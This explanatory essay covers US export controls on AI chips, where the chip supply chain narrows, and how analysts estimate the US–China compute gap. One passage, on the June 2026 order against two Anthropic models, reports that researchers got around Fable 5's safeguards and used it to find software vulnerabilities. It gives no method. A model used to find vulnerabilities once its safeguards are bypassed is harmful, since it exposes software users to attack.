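# Control of AI chips and the belief that an AI lead can be held

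## What does it mean to hold an AI lead through control of chips?

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised chips, and a small number of companies, most in the United States or allied countries, make those chips and the machines that produce them. Since October 2022 the American government has used that position to limit what China can buy, mainly through export controls, which legally require a licence before goods, software or know-how go to certain countries or users. The policy is based on the belief that the country with the most and best chips will have the strongest AI, and that a government can measure this advantage and keep it by refusing chips to a rival. This belief matters beyond trade because a state that thinks it holds a lead it can keep has less reason to accept an agreement that would narrow the lead, even one that would make both sides safer.

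### What the chips do

The usual AI chip is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images (Hwang, 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*). Drawing an image involves many small calculations that can be done at the same time, so a GPU has many cores that work in parallel. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, need the same sort of arithmetic. The industry calls the computing power that trains and runs AI systems "compute", and most of it comes from chips like these, wired together by the thousand in data centers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a chip from the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, according to calculations in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

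Training is the process that produces a model. One example is GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI. Engineers gathered almost a trillion words for it and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, according to *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET. The model had around 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. It predicted the next word in a passage, and the training program compared the prediction with the real word and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this across the whole collection took days on high-performance computers.

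Running a finished model, called inference, uses chips to compute answers without changing the model's parameters. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training takes, but a popular model answers millions of people. Sastry and colleagues collect estimates from around 2019 to 2021 that inference already made up 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy use and about 90 percent of the machine-learning workload at Amazon's cloud business. Inference has since become a way to raise ability as well, because a model tends to do better when it uses more compute to reason before it answers, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes. So a country's stock of chips affects how good its models are, how many copies it can run, and how long each copy can work on a problem.

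### Why more compute has meant stronger models

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as its developers add compute, data and parameters. These relationships, known as scaling laws, are power laws, which means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Progress was therefore predictable but expensive, since each further cut of that proportion required ten times as much compute as the one before.

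Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building bigger clusters. A large stock of chips also lets researchers try more ideas. The scaling laws predict a model's average error, but they are much less reliable about which particular skills will appear and when.

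*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines whether leading AI developers are ahead because they have more compute or because they know more. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Among frontier models, the strongest at a given time, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance.

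Compute appears to matter less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Among the major developers, the smallest model able to reach one fixed, modest score needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period than at its start. The sample leaves out reasoning models, so it cannot show how much compute helps when it is used at the time of answering. On this evidence, compute has mattered a great deal for who reaches a level of ability first, but much less for who reaches it eventually.

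### How compute became the input to control

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms, and all three require skilled people. For most of the 2010s, policy debate focused on data and algorithms. Hwang was among the first to argue that hardware deserved more attention as a point of control, because its production is more centralised than that of software or data, easier to monitor, and harder to move out of regulators' reach. He named export controls as one way to use that control. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because new methods might need less compute, and worry about access to chips might push researchers to find them.

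The argument reached government through a few people. In the summer of 2020 Ben Buchanan, then a scholar at CSET, wrote in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policymakers were focusing on the wrong ingredients of AI. He described advanced compute as a "powerful point of leverage between nations". He joined the White House the next year. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview from late 2025, he says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, as the scaling laws took shape, and that he and a handful of colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls in place.

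The chip controls were a bet that the scaling laws would hold, and some of the officials who made it knew that. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that some officials were certain the laws would hold, while he thought it only a strong possibility. They judged the controls worthwhile either way. The legal method dated from 2020, when the first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, by claiming authority over any chip made with American technology. The Biden administration applied the same logic to certain types of chip for all of China.

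Sastry and colleagues later gave the fullest account of why compute suits this kind of control. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill industrial buildings and draw enormous power. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Regulators can measure the speeds of chips and add them up, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. Data and algorithms have none of these properties once someone publishes them, because anyone can easily copy a file. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. People are even harder to control, because nobody has a good measure of talent and civil liberties rightly limit a state's control over where researchers go and what they think about.

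This account has gaps, several of which it acknowledges. A data center can be hidden underground or inside another factory, and counting chips does not reveal what anyone is running on them. The account also deals with control in general and does not target a particular country. It discusses an international registry of AI chips, for example, and chips that are easy to count would help two rivals check each other's compliance with a shared limit as well as help one deny chips to the other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile history of the policy, complains that the idea developed among people worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, then narrowed in 2021 and 2022 into a plan for slowing China.

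### "As large of a lead as possible"

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the clearest official statement of this aim at a technology summit on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" in export controls, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. As they advanced, it could sell them somewhat better technology and still stay ahead. He said this approach was no longer suitable. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

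Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making them. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once ran the department's export controls, calls the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Some analysts now speak of a Sullivan Doctrine.

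Sullivan's famous sentence is vague. It refers to chips, not directly to AI models, and gives no unit for the lead or date by which the lead should have served its purpose. Shortly afterward, he praised the sanctions that had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He said such controls could, over time, degrade an adversary's abilities on the battlefield, which is a larger ambition than staying ahead of a rival.

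The administration did not seek the largest lead it could have. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Jake Sullivan*, the former adviser said it was wary of Chinese retaliation, wanted to leave ordinary commerce alone, and needed to bring allies and American companies along. He said he did not want "a total technology blockade". Buchanan said in the ChinaTalk interview that he would have gone further and faster.

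### Three things a lead can mean

Officials and analysts use the word "lead" for at least three different conditions.

A lead in time means reaching each level of AI capability months or years before a rival does. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in July, the American lead is six months. McGuire and his host, Sebastian Mallaby, debate the value of such a lead in the CFR podcast. Mallaby thinks that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to work in its economy and armed forces. McGuire replies that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, and he expects the controls to have more effect as frontier models need more chips. Buchanan is also referring to a lead in time when he says in the ChinaTalk interview that an advantage in compute "buys us time", and that a country that wastes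 this time gets no credit for having gained it.

A lead in quantity means having more total compute than a rival, and so being able to run more AI, regardless of whose model is better. Two countries might have equally good models while one can run ten times as many copies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million.

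Lasting denial means keeping a rival below a given level of AI capability indefinitely. For example, China would never obtain a model able to break into well-defended networks, however long it tried. American policy has sometimes used the language of denial. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries, as David Feith recounts in a piece for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. But denying compute keeps a rival from a capability only if the rival has no other way to reach it.

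Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Harithas estimated that China had a threefold shortage of chips, but judged that it could still gather in one place the roughly 100,000 that the largest American training runs then used. CSIS thus describes a big lead in quantity that might yield no lead in time. A lead in time can also last for years without permanently denying anyone a capability. If the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls fiftyfold in about two years, as Mertens and colleagues found for one modest threshold, a country with few chips will still reach that score, but later. The strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 was good evidence against lasting denial at that level of ability, but it was very little evidence of how many copies of such a model China could run. Many observers nevertheless took the release as proof that the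 controls had failed.

### From a lead to a contest over gains

A distinction from the study of international relations explains the link between chips and diplomacy. Absolute gains are what a state gets from an agreement, regardless of what others get. A government that cares only about absolute gains will sign any agreement that leaves its country better off than no agreement would.

Relative gains are what a state gets from an agreement compared with what its rival gets. A government that gives them heavy weight may turn down a deal that benefits both countries, because the rival would benefit more. (The "relative" advantages in Sullivan's speech are something else, his name for the old policy of staying a fixed distance ahead.)

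Suppose Washington and Beijing could each lower the risk of a catastrophic AI accident by capping the size of training runs. Both would gain in absolute terms. But a cap would constrain the country with more chips more tightly, so that country would also give up part of its lead. This loss matters more if the lead would otherwise have lasted.

The argument about holding an AI lead through chips therefore has three linked claims. Few suppliers make the critical goods, so a state can measure its lead. It can defend that lead by denying the goods to its rival. Because the lead looks measurable and lasting, the state presses for relative gains and becomes harder to bargain with. Christian Chung, a former intelligence officer, makes the first two claims almost in full in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. He writes that America has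 roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, that its lead depends on controlling access to them, and that preserving China's shortfall in chip production should be the "linchpin" of strategy. Feith adds that the advantage will last only if American and allied policy preserves it. The third claim is about how governments behave, and The Cairo Review holds that events have already confirmed it, because the contest over compute is blocking work on international rules for AI safety.

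Each claim can be false even if the others are true. There may be few suppliers, but the chip count can still be misleading. The CSIS projection, for instance, leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centers that Chinese firms rent. A lead that is easy to measure may still be impossible to defend for long. The claim about bargaining depends only on a government believing that its lead will last, since a government that is wrong about this has the same reason to refuse a deal as one that is right.

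## Where does the supply of AI chips narrow, and who controls it?

The argument that controlling chips can preserve an AI lead starts with the claim that few suppliers make the critical goods. That claim is largely true of the steps that turn a design into a working chip, but much less true of the data centers that house the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, announced in 2024, go through all of these steps.

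### From a design to a working chip

Nvidia's engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange a Blackwell chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together hold more than 85 percent of the market for this software, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is a formerly American company with a German owner. A new supplier would need each factory's help to learn in detail what that factory can print. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the Blackwell, certifies its latest design methods with the same three firms, according to ABI Research.

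Nvidia dominates chip design. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to cause a major shift in the market. A rival has to match Nvidia's software as well as its chips, because programmers have spent nearly twenty years building on CUDA, its programming system. Market shares are less informative for chip design because Google and Amazon also design AI chips and use many of them in their own data centers. But both companies are also American, and the main designer outside the United States is China's Huawei.

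The supply narrows most at extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it delivered 48 in 2025, according to the Substack writer Winston. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors. Winston counts about eleven reflections, each returning at most 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent reaches the silicon.

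ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on developing EUV. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, it bought Cymer, a light-source company in San Diego, to speed up the work, and the German company Zeiss supplies the optics. In its *Strategic report* for 2025, ASML counts 5,100 suppliers, and its chief executive says that its newest EUV machine took almost ten years, although the company already knew how to build the previous model.

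TSMC uses these machines to make the Blackwell's processors. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 TSMC had 75 percent of the market for making other companies' chips, against 6 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. These figures include old and simple chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processors. Samsung has EUV machines and plenty of money, but Counterpoint still sees its low yield (the proportion of chips that work) as its main obstacle to winning orders for advanced chips. Engineers improve yields largely by running a production line and correcting its faults, so even a well-funded newcomer would probably need years.

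Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit next to the processors and feed them data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of this market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). One bad layer can ruin a stack, so if each of twelve layers had a 99 percent chance of working, only about 89 percent of the stacks would work. An experienced memory maker can still gain market share quickly, as Samsung did from 15 percent a year earlier. China's CXMT went from 4 to 10 percent of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built, but Counterpoint lists no HBM share for it.

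TSMC then joins the processors and memory on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring, a form of packaging it calls CoWoS. Counterpoint reports that demand for advanced packaging still exceeds supply, and lists TSMC's growing CoWoS capacity among the reasons for the company's rising share. Intel and two packaging specialists, Amkor of the United States and ASE of Taiwan, offer alternatives. However, a fault at this stage can waste finished processors and memory, so customers have good reason to hesitate before switching.

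### What makes a hub usable for denial

A government can use a monopoly to deny others a product only if it has authority over the supplier. In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks for money, data and goods tend to grow around a few central hubs, because hubs are efficient and users go where other users already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

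Denial works only if the people cut off have no good way around the hub, and if the state has legal authority over whoever runs it and institutions that can give them orders. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, met these conditions. It is a Belgian cooperative, but the European Union and the United States had power over it, and in 2012 they made it disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. Many of the internet's hubs are in the United States, but Washington has rarely used them to cut people off. Farrell and Newman think this is partly because it was committed to an open internet, and partly because it lacked institutions designed to make technology companies do it.

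A bank cut off from SWIFT loses its payment messaging service at once, but chips already delivered to a buyer keep working. Refusing to sell chips therefore limits how many a rival can add but doesn't take away the ones it has. Chipmaking machines fall in between because they need spare parts and servicing.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Commerce Department claims authority over foreign-made chips under the foreign direct product rule, which it used to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The rule covers goods made with particular American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology. The maker needs an American licence to send listed kinds of these goods to listed destinations or customers.

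Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip that can do 400 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. The US Commerce Department multiplies the trillions of operations per second by the number of bits, which gives 6,400, above its limit of 4,800. The Shanghai company used Synopsys or Cadence software to design the chip, and TSMC's production line contains machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The finished chips would go to China. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to ship them, even though neither TSMC nor the Shanghai company is American and the chips never enter the United States.

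TSMC complies because refusing would risk its access to American software, machines and customers. Without that dependence, the legal claim would have little force. The Commerce Department also punishes suppliers under its direct authority. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a July 2025 settlement in which an American design-software company faced a $95 million penalty and $45 million in forfeitures for illegal exports to a blacklisted Chinese organisation.

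A customer can also lie about what a chip is for. Commerce therefore presumes that an advanced chip from a designer it has not approved is a controlled AI chip, unless the factory or packaging firm can show otherwise. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways to show this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption forces TSMC to investigate its customers, which is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

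### The chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The controls of October 2022 applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 for speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. The company then offered Chinese customers the A800, which needed no licence because its connection was slower.

Commerce dropped the connection test in October 2023, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800. To stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips, officials also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scored only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. From that November, the licence requirement also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. According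 to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Commerce confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force.

In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to HBM. They covered stacks with a memory bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included all HBM then in production. Without this control, a Chinese company that could make its own processors could still have bought Korean memory for them. The foreign direct product rule applied the control to stacks made in South Korea.

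The outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion framework in January 2025. It extended licensing to most of the world, with few limits for close allies and caps on chip sales to many other countries. The framework also covered the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the framework exempted models whose weights were already widely available. In May 2025, just before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime.

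Decisions to allow some sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China have since loosened the limits, while a November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad tightened them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that loosening the threshold for controls reduced the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

### Control that depends on allies

The US government has direct authority over Nvidia, Micron, the two American design-software companies and the American makers of factory equipment, but not over the Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. Those suppliers' own governments have some control over them.

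ASML needs Dutch licences for its exports. After American lobbying, the Dutch government has withheld licences for EUV machines bound for China since 2019, and in 2023 it also restricted exports of the more advanced machines of the previous generation, known as DUV. When the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Washington was relying on these governments to refuse licences themselves. Refusing them is costly for ASML. Tom's Hardware reports that China took 33 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2025, by number, and the United States only 12 percent.

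South Korea's interest is different because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need a steady supply of American equipment. At the end of 2025, the Commerce Department removed three of the companies' Chinese facilities from a program that had let them receive certain controlled goods without individual licences, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The change gave the department more power over Korean investments, but it also gave Seoul a reason to worry about the next round of controls.

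The dependence on Taiwan is more dangerous. The United States can use TSMC to deny chips to China, but China claims the island and could stop TSMC's production there with an attack or blockade. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its leading capacity remains in Taiwan. American companies buy far more of these chips than Chinese companies can, so they would lose more new supply if production stopped.

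### From chips to models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce used export controls to order the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone.

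The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, though it had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. On 26 June, Commerce allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports.

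Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that lawyers found the order so unusual because Commerce treated a model itself as a controlled item and its use over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls that choice of rule odd. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

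The company that runs a model can cut off a user within minutes, whereas chips are much harder to recall. But the order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They argue that relying on foreign models has become a security risk for those countries. Among other measures, they propose keeping open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, as a backup. Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, so users whom Washington cuts off have at least a partial substitute.

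### Why data centers are the weakest chokepoint

Ownership of AI data centers is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of an H100's. Its data cover chips from five major designers and miss some owners.

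These five companies own most of the chips because they have bought most of them. Besides chips, a competitor needs electricity, land and capital, which are available in many countries, including China. Once it has the chips, it can build a data center quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, said it built one with 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. Power may be scarce in some regions, but no government can withhold it from the rest of the world in the way that EUV machines can be withheld.

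Washington can order an American data-center owner to turn away a customer, but the customer may be able to rent from an owner elsewhere. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, whoever owns the building.

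## Can an AI lead be measured by counting chips?

Counting chips gives a rough idea of how much more compute one country has than another, but it is a much weaker guide to whose models are better. In the main counts, the United States has about five to fourteen times as much compute as China, depending on what the researchers include.

### From sales records to H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers usually infer the number from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from Epoch AI, explains how this works for each large supplier. For example, AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and its main model that year sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, $5 billion would mean between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. In practice, the researchers also have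 to estimate the mix of models sold each quarter.

The researchers use different methods for other suppliers. For Amazon, they start with satellite images and company statements about two large sites, which hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips, and assume that this is roughly half of all Trainium2s in use. For Huawei, they rely on outside estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

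Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* then assigns the chips to owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. It counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out. Because many of the inputs are guesses, a program repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values. Epoch publishes the middle result and a range that contains 90 percent of them.

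Customs records are another way to count chips. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade data can show where they go next. But customs categories are broad, and the three used in data published with the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* include some ordinary computer equipment and miss some AI products. In July 2025, American records for one of these categories showed more than twice as much arriving from Taiwan as Taiwanese records showed leaving for the United States. Across all three categories, the two countries' totals were within about 3 percent of each other, so most of that month's disagreement seems to come from officials classifying the same goods differently.

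To add up chips of different power, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Nvidia rates the H20, a weaker chip it designed for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1,495,000 H20s, or roughly 224,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, so about 97,000 of them would equal those H20s in total peak speed.

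### Owners, locations and users

The Chinese company ByteDance uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, so the chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar mismatches across the industry. For example, companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the report's map of the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor territory is enough to show that a government has control.

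Import data show where chips go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. It reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while the five big American owners hold more than 70 percent. These figures exclude smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

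An older approach is to list the large clusters that researchers can identify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing power on its list was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The Federal Reserve says the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its staff treat the Chinese figure as a minimum. A slide in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) presents the same percentages as shares of all "global frontier AI compute" and says the United States "controls" its 75 percent. The list covers too little of the world's capacity to support such a broad claim.

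ChinaTalk uses the widest definition, counting chips that Chinese users bought legally, smuggled, made domestically or rented abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch then estimated for the leading chip designers worldwide.

| What the researchers count | United States | China | Main gap |
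|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips have ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Who owned chips at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70%, for five companies | Just over 5% | Smuggled and rented chips |
| Where known large clusters are (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | About 75% | 15% | Most of the world's compute |
| What Chinese users can reach (ChinaTalk) | No direct estimate | About 14% | Chips that have since burned out remain in the total |

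Most of the difference between 5 and 14 percent comes from which chips each estimate counts. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to nearly 1.2 million H100e, or 6 percent of the 20 million, which is close to Epoch's ownership figure. Adding chips from smaller Chinese designers raises the share to 7 percent, then smuggled chips raise it to 9 percent and rented chips to 14 percent.

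Some chips are hard to place under any definition. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China, according to Reuters reporting cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Counting them would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to which developers have the most compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's main AI lab about 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

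These five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, roughly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese users. Much of the remaining American compute goes to other uses. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but DeepMind used about a third of that. The rest went to cloud customers and to Google's own products, including search and advertising. Chinese companies have similar uses for their chips, so comparing China's whole total with the American labs alone does not measure the gap in frontier research.

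### Speed, memory and software

The ratio also depends on whether researchers count chips or measure computing power. By one estimate, China has about 18 percent of the world's chips but 10 percent of the computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on less powerful chips, partly as a result of export controls. This helps explain why the CSIS projection for the end of 2025, which counted chips, gave the United States only about three times as many as China.

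Peak speed does not account for a chip's memory. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The processor often has to wait for this, so a chip with faster memory can produce more text even if it calculates no faster. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, and each counts as one H100e. But the H200 can read 4.8 terabytes of data per second and the H100 only 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H200 also has more memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with one widely used model.

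The H20 is even harder to count. It is worth only 0.15 of an H100 by speed, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better for inference because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. If each H20 counted as one H100 for inference, ChinaTalk's total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

Comparisons between Nvidia and Huawei have the same problem. Nvidia's B300 has about 4.5 times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT in the 8-bit operations that H100e measures, and 6.75 times in 4-bit operations, which use less precise numbers. It has twice the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from memory. One B300 therefore equals anywhere from 2 to 6.75 Ascends, depending on the measure. Speed matters more for training and bandwidth matters more for many kinds of inference, though real work needs both.

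In November 2026, Epoch introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The choice of measure affects even the measured rate of growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while total 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

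Real programs also rarely reach a chip's peak speed. Slow memory or networking can hold back a chip with a high advertised speed, according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*. Better software can get much more work from the same chip without changing its H100e value. On one reasoning test, Nvidia's GB300 systems did 2.77 times as much work per chip as they had six months earlier, almost entirely because of software, according to an article published by the software company Nutanix.

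This probably means the official specifications overstate China's relative computing power. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their promised performance, and Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips. If Chinese users got half the share of peak speed from their chips that American users did, a seven-to-one ratio on paper would be fourteen to one in practice.

### What a count says about the quality of models

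Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the differences among frontier models. Suppose the best American and Chinese models used training compute in proportion to the two national totals, and the Chinese model scored 50 percent on their exam. Their results suggest that an American model with five times the compute would score about 63 percent, and one with fourteen times the compute about 71 percent. A nearly threefold disagreement about the ratio would therefore change the predicted score by only eight points. But the number of copies a country can run is proportional to its compute, so the same error matters far more for a lead in the number of copies.

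National totals are a poor guide to the largest training run a country can do, however, because one run needs many chips working closely together. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. That is a gap of about fourteen to one, twice the ratio in the import data.

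A small share of the world's chips can fill a very large cluster. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The size of model China can train depends on how many chips one developer can bring together, which a national total does not measure.

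Even a developer's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than to training final models.

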